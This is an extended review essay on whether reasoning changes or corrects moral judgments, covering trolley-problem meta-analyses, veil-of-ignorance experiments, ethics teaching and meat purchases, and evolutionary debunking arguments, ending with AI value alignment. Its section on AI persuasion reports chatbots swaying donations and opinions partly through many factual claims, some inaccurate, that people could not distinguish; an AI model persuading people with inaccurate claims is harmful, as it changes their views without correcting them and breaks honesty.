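Even the small positive estimate may be too high. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a small study if it supports the theory, and Rehren found almost no small published studies with results in the opposite direction. The trim-and-fill method, which estimates the missing results and adds them back, added 17 and brought the average to about zero. PET-PEESE uses the relation between a study's precision and its result to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. It gave a negative figure, but it tends to overcorrect, so Rehren prefers to read this as a sign that there is no effect.

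The best evidence for Greene's account in the meta-analysis comes from studies with successful manipulation checks, which test whether the method worked, for instance whether people told to deliberate really took longer. A method that does not alter how people think cannot test the theory. The effect in these studies was statistically significant but small (*g* = 0.11), and it did not differ reliably from the effect in the other studies. The corrections for publication bias were applied to the whole collection, not to this group separately. When researchers combined several methods, which should have influenced people's thinking most strongly, the average effect was slightly in the opposite direction to the one Greene's account predicts.

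A defender of Greene's account could also argue that most of the methods failed to change how much people reasoned. Rehren replies that the studies would then be uninformative, so they could not support the account either. Objecting that sacrificial dilemmas are a bad measure of consequentialist thinking would also undermine the account, because most of Greene's own evidence comes from them. Process dissociation does not clearly support the prediction either. In 12 studies that allowed it, the effect on concern for outcomes was 0.11, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.23, which includes zero.

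These results are evidence against the view that reasoning generally makes people's verdicts much more consequentialist. They are much weaker evidence that reasoning has no effect. The results varied far more than chance would explain, mostly within studies rather than between them. If deliberation leads one person to approve of a sacrifice and another to reject it, the two changes cancel out in the average. Kahane would expect something like this, because he thinks reasoning can lead to either kind of verdict. Haidt would expect verdicts to stay much the same, but a meta-analysis of verdicts can't test his other prediction, that people's justifications would get worse.

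### What people think about when they reflect

Load and time pressure change how much people can think. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, instead varied what people thought about. They told some participants to think of reasons that would justify their answers and others to follow their gut reactions, then analysed the answers with the CNI model.

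In all three experiments, thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms but not to consequences, as Kara-Yakoubian reported. The result held regardless of how long people took, so extra time does not explain it. In the third experiment, thinking about reasons also increased sensitivity to norms compared with pausing to think about intuitions.

The result is awkward for Haidt as well as for Greene, because people looked for reasons before they answered and the search changed their answers. But in the first experiment, Ng and colleagues told the reasons group that they would have to justify some of their decisions afterwards. Participants may have chosen verdicts that would be easy to defend, and "killing is wrong" needs less explaining than a sacrifice does. Reasoning would still have affected their judgments, but its aim would have been to satisfy an audience, much as Haidt supposes.

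When the researchers looked only at dilemmas like Switch and Footbridge, the two groups in the first experiment did not differ reliably, so an ordinary trolley experiment would not have detected the change.

A result from Zheng and colleagues contradicts Greene's prediction more directly. They asked 102 students to decide what they would do in four dilemmas while remembering a pattern of dots, which was complicated for some students and easy for others. In the "action" version of the trolley story, the student could divert the trolley herself. In the "omission" version, a friend was about to divert it and the student could stop him, so five people would live if she did nothing.

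Students with the harder pattern were more willing to sacrifice someone in the action dilemmas, whereas Greene's account predicts they would be less willing. Load made no difference in the omission dilemmas. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people need attention to consider their own responsibility for causing harm. With less attention, they may rely more on a quick intuition that favours saving more people.

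That explanation agrees with Białek and De Neys's evidence that people can grasp the consequences intuitively, and with Ng's finding that reflection strengthens norms. But the study is small, and it asked "Would you do it?" rather than whether the act was right. People may be willing to do something they think is wrong, or unwilling to do something they think is permissible, which is why Rehren excluded studies that asked this kind of question. The result also fits poorly with Gawronski and colleagues' finding that load makes people prefer inaction, because Zheng's students became more willing to act.

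### Reasoning over days and in conversation

These experiments mostly measure what happens in a few seconds or minutes. But a woman might spend a week deciding whether to report her brother for tax fraud. She might find out how much he owes, ask a friend what he would do, and remember how she judged a colleague in a similar position. If an experimenter then asked for her verdict while she was trying to remember a string of digits, she would probably give the one she had already reached, because the digits would interfere only with her thinking at that moment and she had done her reasoning during the week.

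Dilemmas also leave out much of what people use reasoning for. The woman's most useful thinking may be about whether her brother meant to cheat and what will happen to his children. The experimenter settles such questions in a trolley story, and participants who realize that a large man might not stop a trolley are supposed to ignore that possibility. Students' doubts about Julie and Mark suggest that people don't always follow these instructions. Researchers who study invented cases may therefore underestimate how much people reason about the facts in real ones. They can also mistake a judgment based on a participant's private assumptions for an intuition without reasons.

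The dumbfounding interviews are closer to a conversation, but the interviewer is a stranger whose job is to reject whatever reasons the student offers, and the student has no stake in the outcome. Friends who disagree usually have longer to talk, can bring up new facts, and may return to the subject after thinking it over. A student who keeps a judgment throughout the interview might still give it up a month later.

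In Royzman's follow-up interviews, the interviewers had students review their earlier answers and pointed out remaining contradictions. One student then gave up her verdict, and another gave up her principle. Kumar and Campbell's idea of consistency reasoning predicts both responses. McHugh and colleagues attribute the changes to social pressure, and two people are too few to decide between these explanations. Asking such people again some weeks later, in private and about a new case, would show whether their views had really changed.

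## Whether reflection and argument change moral judgments and conduct

The student who gave up her verdict on Julie and Mark changed her moral judgment, but she may not have corrected it. A change is a correction only if the new judgment is better supported than the old one. Flattery, tiredness and false claims can change a judgment too, so an experimenter who records only the change learns how easily people change their minds but not how well they reason.

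Researchers have no agreed list of right answers to moral questions, but they can look for signs of correction that don't require one. If people are correcting their judgments, good arguments should move them more than bad ones. Their judgments should also depend less on things everyone considers irrelevant, such as which of two stories they read first or whether they stand to gain from the verdict.

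### Overriding a first reaction

In 2012, Paxton, Ungar and Greene had participants read about consensual sex between adult siblings, and then either a strong or a weak argument in the siblings' defence. The strong argument was that people evolved to feel disgust at incest because it can lead to birth defects, which these siblings had prevented by using contraception. The weak one was that their lovemaking added to the love in the world. Some participants could answer at once, while others had to wait two minutes. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only among those who had to wait.

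This is better evidence for reasoning than a change of verdict alone would be. Both arguments supported the same conclusion, so participants who merely wanted to please the experimenter should have accepted either. But the experiment used only one story and one pair of arguments, and it cannot show whether people overrode their disgust or stopped feeling it.

Greene later tried asking people a question instead of giving them an argument. The question is based on Rawls's proposal that fair principles for a society are those people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. In the experiments, participants first imagine that they are equally likely to be any of the people at risk in a dilemma, and say what they would want for themselves. In Footbridge, they would be much more likely to survive if someone pushes the man off the bridge. They then judge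 the ordinary version of the dilemma, in which they are not one of the six people at risk.

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, report seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. People who had done the veil-of-ignorance exercise were more likely to approve of the push than people who had not. They were also more likely to approve of taking one hospital patient off oxygen to save nine earthquake victims. In another experiment, described by Suttie (2019) in *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions*, American participants chose between a charity that would cure two people of blindness in India and one that would cure one person in the United States. The researchers donated $200 to the charity chosen by one randomly selected participant. More people chose the Indian charity after the exercise.

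The exercise involves impartiality, arithmetic and imagining other people's positions. To separate these elements, the researchers asked 735 people about a self-driving car that can either hit nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. One group imagined having a 9 in 10 chance of being a pedestrian. The other imagined having a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger, which takes just as much arithmetic but is not impartial. The first group was more favourable to cars that save the nine pedestrians.

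Participants' earlier answers may have affected that comparison. Someone with a 90% chance of being the passenger has a selfish reason to want the car to drive on, so the two groups had probably just given opposite answers and may then have stayed close to them. Huang, Greene and Bazerman report that anchoring, the influence of an earlier answer on a later one, cannot explain their results. That reduces the concern, but a comparison exercise that favoured neither answer would be more convincing.

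In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, the same three researchers argue that their findings support consequentialist approaches to ethics. This doesn't follow from the change in people's judgments alone. Someone who thinks the push violates the victim's rights can say that the exercise misleads people by asking them to think about their own chances and leaving out rights. Rawls used the veil to argue against utilitarianism. He thought people behind it would protect their basic liberties and the position of the worst-off before trying to raise total welfare.

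The case for correction is stronger when the exercise removes a bias. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (2021), Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic about a hospital's last ventilator. A 65-year-old has arrived moments before a 25-year-old, and whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. Some participants first imagined having an even chance of being either patient. Saving the younger patient would then give them an average of 27.5 more years of life, compared with 7.5 for saving the older one.

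Without the exercise, older participants opposed giving priority to the young, but with it they supported the policy, and the difference between age groups disappeared. The researchers found this pattern in a study of 414 participants and again in one of 1,276. People's age should not determine which policy they judge to be right, so the older participants seem to have corrected a bias. But an exercise that led everybody to favour "first come, first served" would have removed the bias just as well. The result shows that people can set their own interests aside, but leaves open which policy is fairer.

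### Choosing to think it over

In all these experiments, the researchers decided that participants would reflect and what they would reflect on. People who decide for themselves to think before judging must also choose what to think about, and that choice seems to matter more than how long they think. In one experiment with trolley problems, participants gave less typical judgments after reasoning against their own view, but not after reasoning for it or after a delay alone. Reasoning against their own view had little effect outside the Switch case, perhaps because people react more strongly to Footbridge.

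On their own, people may not look for opposing reasons, or may give them little weight. In 2018, Matthew Stanley and colleagues had participants choose between two options in a moral dilemma and then read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both. Participants who read only opposing reasons changed their minds slightly more often than those who read only supporting ones. Whatever they read, most participants kept their original decision, and they rated the reasons for their own side as better.

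Haidt would expect this result, but it doesn't clearly show bias. A dilemma has good reasons on both sides by design, so someone who had already considered the opposing reasons and found them weaker would also rate them lower and keep her decision. The study shows that reading reasons seldom reverses a decision about a dilemma, but it is weaker evidence about cases where someone has overlooked a fact or consideration that would settle the question.

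Comparing cases is a form of reflection people can do alone. Barak-Corren, Bazerman and two colleagues report in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (2017) that people judge more consistently when they consider two moral dilemmas at the same time. This fits Kumar and Campbell's account of consistency reasoning. However, a person can become consistent by giving up the better of two judgments, so greater consistency is only a partial sign of correction.

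### Whether years of practice improve intuitions

Professional philosophers have spent years examining moral arguments, and many know the trolley problem well. If reasoning trains people's intuitions, as Sauer proposes, philosophers should be among those who benefit. Some philosophers accept experiments showing that irrelevant details sway ordinary people's intuitions, but argue that experts' training makes their intuitions more reliable.

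Order effects provide a test of whether reflection corrects moral judgments. People who read Footbridge first tend to judge Switch more harshly than people who read Switch first, although the order has no bearing on whether either act is right. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of stories about double effect, acts and omissions, and moral luck (whether bad results can make someone more blameworthy). The order changed the judgments of all three groups by similar amounts. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. They seem, at least in part, to have chosen principles to match the verdicts they had just given.

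Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested whether the order effects arose because philosophers answered without stopping to think. They made some of the philosophers wait before answering and encouraged them to consider variants of the story and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the order effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said that they were experts on these specific questions or had held a stable opinion before the experiment.

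The 2015 study also tested the effect of wording with a well-known puzzle about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a 1 in 3 chance of saving everyone and a 2 in 3 chance of saving no one. Most people prefer the certain programme when they read how many will be saved, and the gamble when they read how many will die, although the outcomes are the same. Philosophers were as susceptible to this as academics in other fields.

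These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that philosophical training generally makes intuitions reliable. A later study, published by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann in 2022, gives the idea slightly more support. They tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, but in some cases they did a little better than laypeople. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich point out that for this idea to hold, philosophers' intuitions would have to be both different from other people's and better. In their experiments, philosophers' intuitions sometimes differed, but the researchers saw no sign that they were more reliable.

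None of these researchers tested the same people before and after training, so philosophers might have been even more prone to such effects before they trained. Philosophers also practise building and criticising arguments more than they practise judging real cases with feedback. The nurse who comes to see a report of theft differently after years on a ward is training in another way, and these studies provide little evidence about that kind of training.

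### The conduct of ethics professors

A person could improve her moral judgments without behaving any better. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared the conduct of ethics professors with that of their colleagues. According to *(Philosophical) Disagreements are not Rational*, such studies have compared philosophers with other people on everyday behaviours including voting, returning library books and common courtesy. They have generally found that ethicists behave much like everyone else.

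The clearest example concerns meat. In a survey of American professors that Schwitzgebel and Rust published in 2014, 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors outside philosophy. When asked about their last evening meal, 37% of ethicists, 33% of other philosophers and 45% of professors outside philosophy said it had included such meat. The groups differed by as much as 41 percentage points in their opinions but by no more than 12 in their reported behaviour.

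This suggests that a career in ethics affects what people say about meat more than what they eat. It doesn't show that studying ethics has no effect on conduct, because these professors chose their subject. People who already found it hard to live up to their principles might be more likely to take up ethics. To measure the effect of teaching ethics, researchers need to assign people at random to be taught it or not.

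### A class on eating meat

In a study published in 2020, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read an article on the assigned topic, could watch a related video, and attended a 50-minute discussion. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

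The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards the figure was still 52% in the charity group but had fallen to 45% in the meat group, a drop of about one-seventh. Because the receipts record what students bought rather than what they told an experimenter, this is some of the best evidence that moral teaching can change conduct. A second measure, based on food vouchers, showed no effect, but few students used the vouchers.

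In a follow-up published in 2023, 730 students read James Rachels's basic argument for vegetarianism and discussed it in small groups. Half also watched a film with footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, and the film made no difference to this, which counts against the suggestion that only upsetting pictures change people's opinions. Among the 113 students whose receipts the researchers could obtain, meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases. It stayed constant in a comparison group of 226 students who had not taken the class. The researchers did not assign students to the two groups at random, so this study is weaker evidence than the first.

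The two studies show that teaching changed students' behaviour, but not which part of the teaching changed it. Students may have been persuaded by the argument. They may also have been influenced by seeing their classmates and teaching assistant take vegetarianism seriously, which would be an example of Haidt's social persuasion link. The receipts also don't show whether students corrected a mistake, since an equally skilful class in defence of meat might have raised meat purchases by as much as these classes lowered them.

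Differences between the two groups make the contrast with ethics professors less puzzling. The students heard one argument about a choice that they would face again within hours and could change with little sacrifice. The professors had formed their eating habits over decades, and may have known about the argument for most of that time.

Written arguments can also raise donations. In 2020, Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman announced the winner of a contest for a philosophical argument that would persuade people to give. Participants decided how much of a possible $10 bonus to donate. Those who read the winning entry, by Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer, gave about $4 on average, and those who read an unrelated text gave about $2.60. The organisers chose the winner because it increased donations, so the result shows the effect of an unusually persuasive argument rather than a typical one.

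### Persuasion by AI systems

A chatbot can argue with far more people at once than a teacher can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with experienced human persuaders in four experiments. In the last, 2,888 people had a typed conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Some talked with Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that the researchers had told to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Others talked with one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity, or with an AI system about an unrelated subject.

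The canvassers raised donations by an average of 6.6 pence relative to the unrelated conversation, and the AI system raised them by 21.3 pence. Most of the AI system's advantage over the canvassers came from larger gifts rather than more donors. But when the researchers offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what people gave. The donors may have acted on a temporary impulse or felt that they had already done their share.

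The other experiments concerned British policy issues, on which people's views combine moral judgments with beliefs about facts. Among the people the researchers reached again 5 to 10 months later, the effect of conversations with an AI system on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points out of 100 to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

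The experiments also give a reason to distinguish changing a judgment from correcting it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and that groups of persuaders who made more claims were more persuasive. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number did. People could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, since the share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to their sense that the other party had made things up. Someone persuaded by false claims has changed her mind without correcting anything, even though her reason looks good to her.

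Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 189 people advice written by the language model GPT-4o on everyday moral dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds that he could get $300 online. People who read advice favoring self-interest gave answers roughly 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read altruistic advice. It made no difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a human philosopher.

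In the second experiment, 490 people first asked a chatbot for help with other problems. For half, the chatbot gave absurd replies, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates were not doing their share. These participants rated it a terrible adviser. The chatbot then gave both groups sensible-sounding advice, drawn from the same set of texts, on a moral dilemma. The advice influenced the participants who had received absurd replies as much as it influenced those who had found the chatbot helpful.

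The third experiment makes it doubtful that this result supports rationalists, although people seemed to attend to what the advice said and not to who gave it. All 663 participants received a recommendation to take the selfish option, accompanied by either plausible reasons, only a restatement of the story, or ridiculous reasons, such as that laptops may become conscious and resent a low price. The recommendation with only a restatement moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and plausible reasons did not reliably move them further. Ridiculous reasons moved them about 7 points the other way.

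Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the advice if it seems good enody and reject it if something is obviously wrong. They note that Krügel and colleagues independently reached a similar result with a sacrificial dilemma. The evidence for deference is good but not decisive. The published averages imply a shift of about 10 points with plausible reasons, and the experiment was too small to rule out a real advantage of 3 points. No group answered twice without advice, so some of the shift may be ordinary inconsistency.

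*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) summarises a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones, but still tended to move their judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological.

### When reasoning seems to work

Where reflection or argument changed people's judgments, somebody else had usually supplied the argument or the question. The veil-of-ignorance exercise, the class on meat and the strong argument about incest all gave people something specific to consider. Philosophers whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman encouraged to reflect in general terms did no better than those who weren't encouraged to. This fits Haidt's view that other people's arguments play a larger role than private reflection.

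Time to think helps if people have something worth thinking about, as the participants with the strong argument did. People are less likely to change their judgment if their initial reaction is strong, which may be why arguing against their own view had more effect on Switch than on Footbridge. An argument seems most likely to change conduct when it concerns a particular act that the person will soon have a chance to do or avoid. There is little evidence about how long such effects last, and the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that a single conversation has only a small lasting effect.

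There is much less evidence that reasoning corrects moral judgments than that it changes them. The most convincing example of correction is the disappearance of self-serving bias in the ventilator studies, followed by the results on strong and weak arguments about incest. For most of the other results, including the fall in meat purchases, someone who disagreed with the conclusion could reasonably say that the participants had been talked into a mistake.

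### A trial of good and bad arguments

Researchers could test whether reasoning corrects moral judgments by varying the quality of an argument separately from its conclusion. They might randomly assign students to read a sound argument, an equally long and confident argument with a hidden flaw, a recommendation with no argument, or something unrelated. The flaw could be a false statistic or a comparison that ignores a relevant difference. Half of the arguments should favour each side, so that a general tendency to agree isn't mistaken for good reasoning.

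Some weeks later, the researchers would reveal the flaw to everyone who had read the faulty argument. They would record private judgments before and after revealing it, and again after six months, together with actual purchases or donations. They should also include a new case to which the sound argument does not apply, because someone who understands the argument should not extend it to that case.

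If the sound argument persuaded more people than the flawed one, and people who had accepted the flawed one gave up its conclusion when they learned of the mistake, that would be good evidence for the rationalist view that reasoning can correct moral judgments. If neither argument persuaded more people than the bare recommendation, deference would better explain the results. Haidt would expect people to keep the flawed argument's conclusion and find another reason for it.

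Such a trial would have to be large. If each student contributed one purchase, researchers would need about 800 students per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in meat purchases from 52% to 45%. They would need about 3,200 per group to detect a difference half that size between the sound and the flawed argument. Collecting several receipts from each student would reduce these numbers, and a chatbot could deliver the arguments cheaply.

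The effect of long practice needs a separate trial. Researchers could test students for order effects and self-serving bias, randomly assign some of them to a year-long course in which they judge real cases and learn how those cases turned out, and then retest everyone. If the students on the course became less prone to these biases even when they had to answer quickly, they would have trained their intuitions. Improvement only when they had time to think would mean they had learned to override their intuitions.

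## Whether an evolutionary origin discredits a moral intuition

When older participants in the ventilator studies stopped favouring their own age group, they corrected what nearly everyone would call a bias. Most moral intuitions are harder to fault. Correcting the intuition that the man in Footbridge must not push requires a reason to think it mistaken, and some philosophers believe its evolutionary origin provides one. They are making a debunking argument, which holds that a belief loses its justification because of what caused it.

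In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) explain the idea with an example based on the philosopher Richard Joyce's work. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe this. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

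An evolutionary origin does not by itself discredit a belief. Depth perception evolved too, but ancestors who misjudged the edge of a cliff were less likely to survive, so its origin is a reason to trust it. A debunking argument therefore needs two premises: that selection shaped the belief, and that selection would have produced it whether or not it was true.

### The argument against some intuitions

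Peter Singer and Joshua Greene use evolution against some moral intuitions and not others. Their argument about the trolley stories has roughly these steps:

1. People judge Footbridge more harshly than Switch largely because the thought of attacking someone at close quarters sets off an emotional reaction.
2. People have this reaction because, for most of human history, close quarters were the only place where violence happened.
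3. Whether someone kills at close quarters or from a distance makes no moral difference.
4. The harsher judgment of Footbridge therefore depends on a feature that does not matter morally.
5. An intuition that depends on such a feature is not good evidence about what is right.
6. The intuition against pushing is therefore not good evidence against consequentialism.

Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, points out that our ancestors could attack one another only by means such as hitting, pushing, strangling, or using a stick or stone. Killing someone by diverting a train has been possible for only a century or two, which is too short a time to have affected our inherited emotions. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was available a million years ago.

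Singer wants to apply this result well beyond trolley cases. Philosophers often reject utilitarianism because it conflicts with common intuitions. For example, a sheriff could stop a mob from killing several innocent people by framing one innocent man. Utilitarianism might require him to do it, and critics conclude that the theory is false. Singer thinks these critics give intuitions too much authority. He also criticises Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit. A scientific theory has to explain observations, but a moral theory has to guide action, so Singer thinks it could be correct even if it conflicted with every common intuition.

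Greene argues in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* that deontological philosophy is largely rationalization. On his view, deontologists feel that an act is wrong and then build a theory of rights or duties to explain the feeling. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if feelings that evolved for other reasons matched an independent moral truth.

Even if every step of the argument is correct, it applies to only part of the difference in how people judge the two trolley stories. Removing personal force, as in Greene's trapdoor version, closed only about half of the gap. The other likely factor is the use of the victim as a means, which many philosophers do consider morally important.

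The argument also doesn't show which judgment to change. If Switch and Footbridge are morally alike, someone could approve of both sacrifices or condemn both. Singer approves of both because one death is a lesser tragedy than five. He calls this a rational intuition and denies that it comes from our evolutionary past, so his case depends on whether some intuitions are free of evolutionary influence.

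### Berker's objection and Greene's reply

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, objects that the science cannot support Singer and Greene's conclusion. If they rely on deontological intuitions being emotional or evolved, their inference is bad, because such responses can be correct. If they rely instead on the claim that closeness is morally irrelevant, they are using a moral judgment that neuroscience and evolutionary biology cannot confirm.

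The numbered argument supports this, because its conclusion follows just as well without step 2. Suppose children learn to dislike pushing because adults scold them for it, as Cushman and Crockett's work suggests. The reaction would then have no special evolutionary history, but anyone who accepts step 3 would still have a reason to distrust it. Rejecting step 3 removes that reason, however old the reaction is.

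Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, agrees that science needs a moral premise to reach a moral conclusion, but thinks a premise that is easy to accept can lead to a surprising conclusion. Researchers have found that race sometimes influences juries in death penalty cases. Almost everyone agrees that it should not, so the finding shows that some verdicts are unjust. Greene thinks personal force similarly influences moral judgments when it should not. He writes that if a friend called from a footbridge to ask for moral advice, you would not ask whether she planned to push or to use a switch.

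This answers part of Berker's objection. People often can't tell which features of a case are influencing them, so experiments can reveal an influence that they would reject. But the useful evidence comes from experiments like the trapdoor one. Evolutionary history still adds little, except perhaps to explain why the influence exists.

Greene's comparison with juries is less convincing. People had good reasons to think race was irrelevant to guilt before anyone studied juries, but the strong reaction to the push is itself some evidence that force matters. Bruni, Mameli and Rini (2014), in *The science of morality and its normative implications*, ask why someone who discovers the conflict should keep the judgment that force is irrelevant and give up the verdict on Footbridge, rather than the reverse. They doubt that everyone shares Greene's view of force, and add that agreement would not prove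 it correct, since a misleading intuition can be popular. Greene also treats physical distance as irrelevant, but the philosopher Frances Kamm has argued that it sometimes matters.

Greene could avoid these difficulties by saying that reasoning is better because it is more useful, for instance in reducing conflict. Bruni and colleagues reply that he would then need evidence that people who rely on reasoning cooperate better than people who rely on intuition. This evidence would have to come from many cultures and periods, and nobody has collected it.

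A deontologist can also accept some of the argument and keep her theory. *On Greene's Neuroscientific Challenge To Deontological Ethics* separates "practical" from "theoretical" intuitions and argues that Greene's evidence undermines only the practical ones. If deontologists can defend their theory without relying on reactions to cases like Footbridge, discrediting those reactions does little to weaken it.

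### The argument against moral realism

The philosopher Sharon Street made a much broader argument in 2006, against moral realism, the view that moral facts do not depend on anyone's attitudes. She argues that selection has greatly influenced human values in general, and that realists have to explain how those values are related to the moral facts.

Realists might say that natural selection and moral facts are unrelated. Evolution would then have led people anywhere near the truth only by extreme luck. Or realists might say that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral facts. Street thinks this is bad science, because a simpler explanation is available. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not they had a duty to care for them.

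How much an evolutionary origin discredits a belief depends on how likely people would be to hold the belief if it were true, compared with if it were false. If people standing near a cliff edge see one 99% of the time, and people on flat ground think they see one 1% of the time, then seeing an edge favours there being one by a factor of 99. But if selection would have made 95% of people believe in special duties to their children whether or not such duties exist, the factor is 95/95, or 1, so people's belief in these duties is no evidence for them.

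This comparison is harder to make for the most basic moral beliefs. Many realists think that torturing someone for fun would be wrong in any possible world, so it is unclear how to work out what people would have believed if such torture were not wrong. Street's worry about coincidence remains, but realists can reasonably ask her to state it more exactly.

Joyce's version, also from 2006, relies on a more specific history. He argues that people make moral judgments because of an innate capacity that evolved to foster cooperation. Since this history explains their judgments without mentioning moral facts, he concludes that the judgments are unjustified. If Prinz is right that moral judgment is a by-product, Joyce's history is wrong. But a sceptic could replace it with a cultural history that also makes no mention of moral facts, so this objection does little to help realists.

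### Whether consequentialism escapes

Street's argument is a problem for Singer and Greene as well as for their opponents. In 2011 Kahane argued that debunking arguments are hard to limit to the intuitions they target. A philosopher who uses evolution to discredit deontological intuitions must show that the intuitions behind her own theory have a better origin.

Singer defends impartiality by appealing to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued in 2012 that evolution undermines egoism but not universal benevolence. Selection should favour concern for oneself, one's relatives and one's partners, but it is hard to see how equal concern for every stranger would have helped anyone leave more offspring. If people accept impartiality anyway, something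 other than selection may have led them to it.

But utilitarianism also needs a view of what is good, because Sidgwick's principle that people should weigh everyone's good equally doesn't specify what that good is. Utilitarians usually answer that pleasure is good and suffering is bad, and few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation. An animal that didn't mind being burned would not live long. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit the feeling that pushing is wrong, it also threatens the belief that the five people's suffering matters.

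Utilitarians can reply that they know suffering is bad from experiencing it. This is plausible, but someone who recoils from the push might also say that they know it is wrong from imagining it. Utilitarians would need to show that experience is a better guide to the value of pain than it is to the wrongness of violence.

### Three ways to resist debunking

Realists such as the philosopher David Enoch offer a third-factor explanation: moral beliefs and moral facts might match because both are related to some third thing, even though neither causes the other. Enoch proposes that this third thing is survival. If survival is at least somewhat good, and selection gave people values that promote survival, then it is no coincidence that those values tend to be roughly right.

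One objection is that this argument assumes survival is good, which is one of the beliefs in question. Enoch's defenders can reply that any defence of a basic source of belief is circular to some degree, since people also rely on their eyes when they study eyesight. But creatures with different values could make the same argument. Darwin's imagined hive-bee people, who kill their brothers out of duty, could say that the good of the hive is good, that selection gave them values that promote it, and that their values are therefore roughly right. If moral facts are independent of both species, at most one can be right.

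Others defend the authority of moral reasoning by comparing it to mathematics. Natural selection did not favour people for understanding advanced mathematics, but mathematicians still have good reasons to believe their theorems. Moral reasoning might similarly take people beyond the concerns they evolved with. Singer believes that if it cannot, we are left with moral scepticism.

Street replies that people can assess a value only in light of their other values, which evolution also influenced. Reasoning can reveal a false factual belief or an inconsistency, but it may not show which of two inconsistent judgments to give up, as the trolley cases illustrate. The comparison with mathematics is therefore only partial, because mathematicians agree far more on which assumptions to start from.

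Street rejects realism. She thinks moral facts are whatever a suitable procedure would produce when applied to people's own values. People's attitudes settle what is polite, so nobody worries that evolution has distorted our beliefs about etiquette. If attitudes also settle what is right, there is no independent moral truth that our evolved intuitions could get wrong. The drawback is that if our species had evolved differently, different acts would have been right.

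Dale and Saad argue that even this doesn't protect every belief. Suppose someone thinks it is always wrong to waste food, and that moral facts are whatever people would accept after reflecting with full information. If that information includes facts about evolution that would lead people to drop the rule against wasting food, then evidence for those facts is evidence against the rule. A further question is whether a claim about the nature of morality could itself be an evolutionary mistake.

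### Choosing values for an AI system

The alignment problem is the problem of making AI systems act on appropriate values. Researchers have to decide which values to aim for, as well as how to get a system to act on them. Dale and Saad argue that debunking arguments affect the choice of values under a wide range of approaches, including those that seem to avoid moral theory.

| What the system should follow | Example | How debunking could affect it |
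|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | What people would want if they were fully informed | People may want the system to take account of where their values came from |
| The result of a procedure | A referendum, or a formula that combines preferences | Debunking may change how people vote, whose preferences count or which procedure seems fair |
| A stated moral standard | Maximise well-being, or act with compassion | Debunking may reduce confidence in the standard |
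| An indirect standard | Whatever the true moral theory requires | The system may have to evaluate debunking arguments itself |

Designers who use the indirect standard need not know what the true moral theory is, but their decision to follow that theory is still suspect if evolution has made all human values unreliable. If there is no way of correcting our values, nobody can make even a reasonable guess at what an AI system should aim for.

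A debunking argument can change a decision even if it is inconclusive. Suppose a designer is 70% confident in a deontological theory, under which an action scores −10, and 30% confident in a consequentialist one, under which it scores +15. If she weights each score by her confidence, the total is −7 + 4.5 = −2.5, so she rejects the action. If a debunking argument shifts her confidence to 55% and 45%, the total becomes −5.5 + 6.75 = +1.25, and she accepts it. If she instead followed whichever theory she found more likely, she would reject the action in both cases. The calculation assumes that the two theories' scores are on a common scale, which is difficult to justify.

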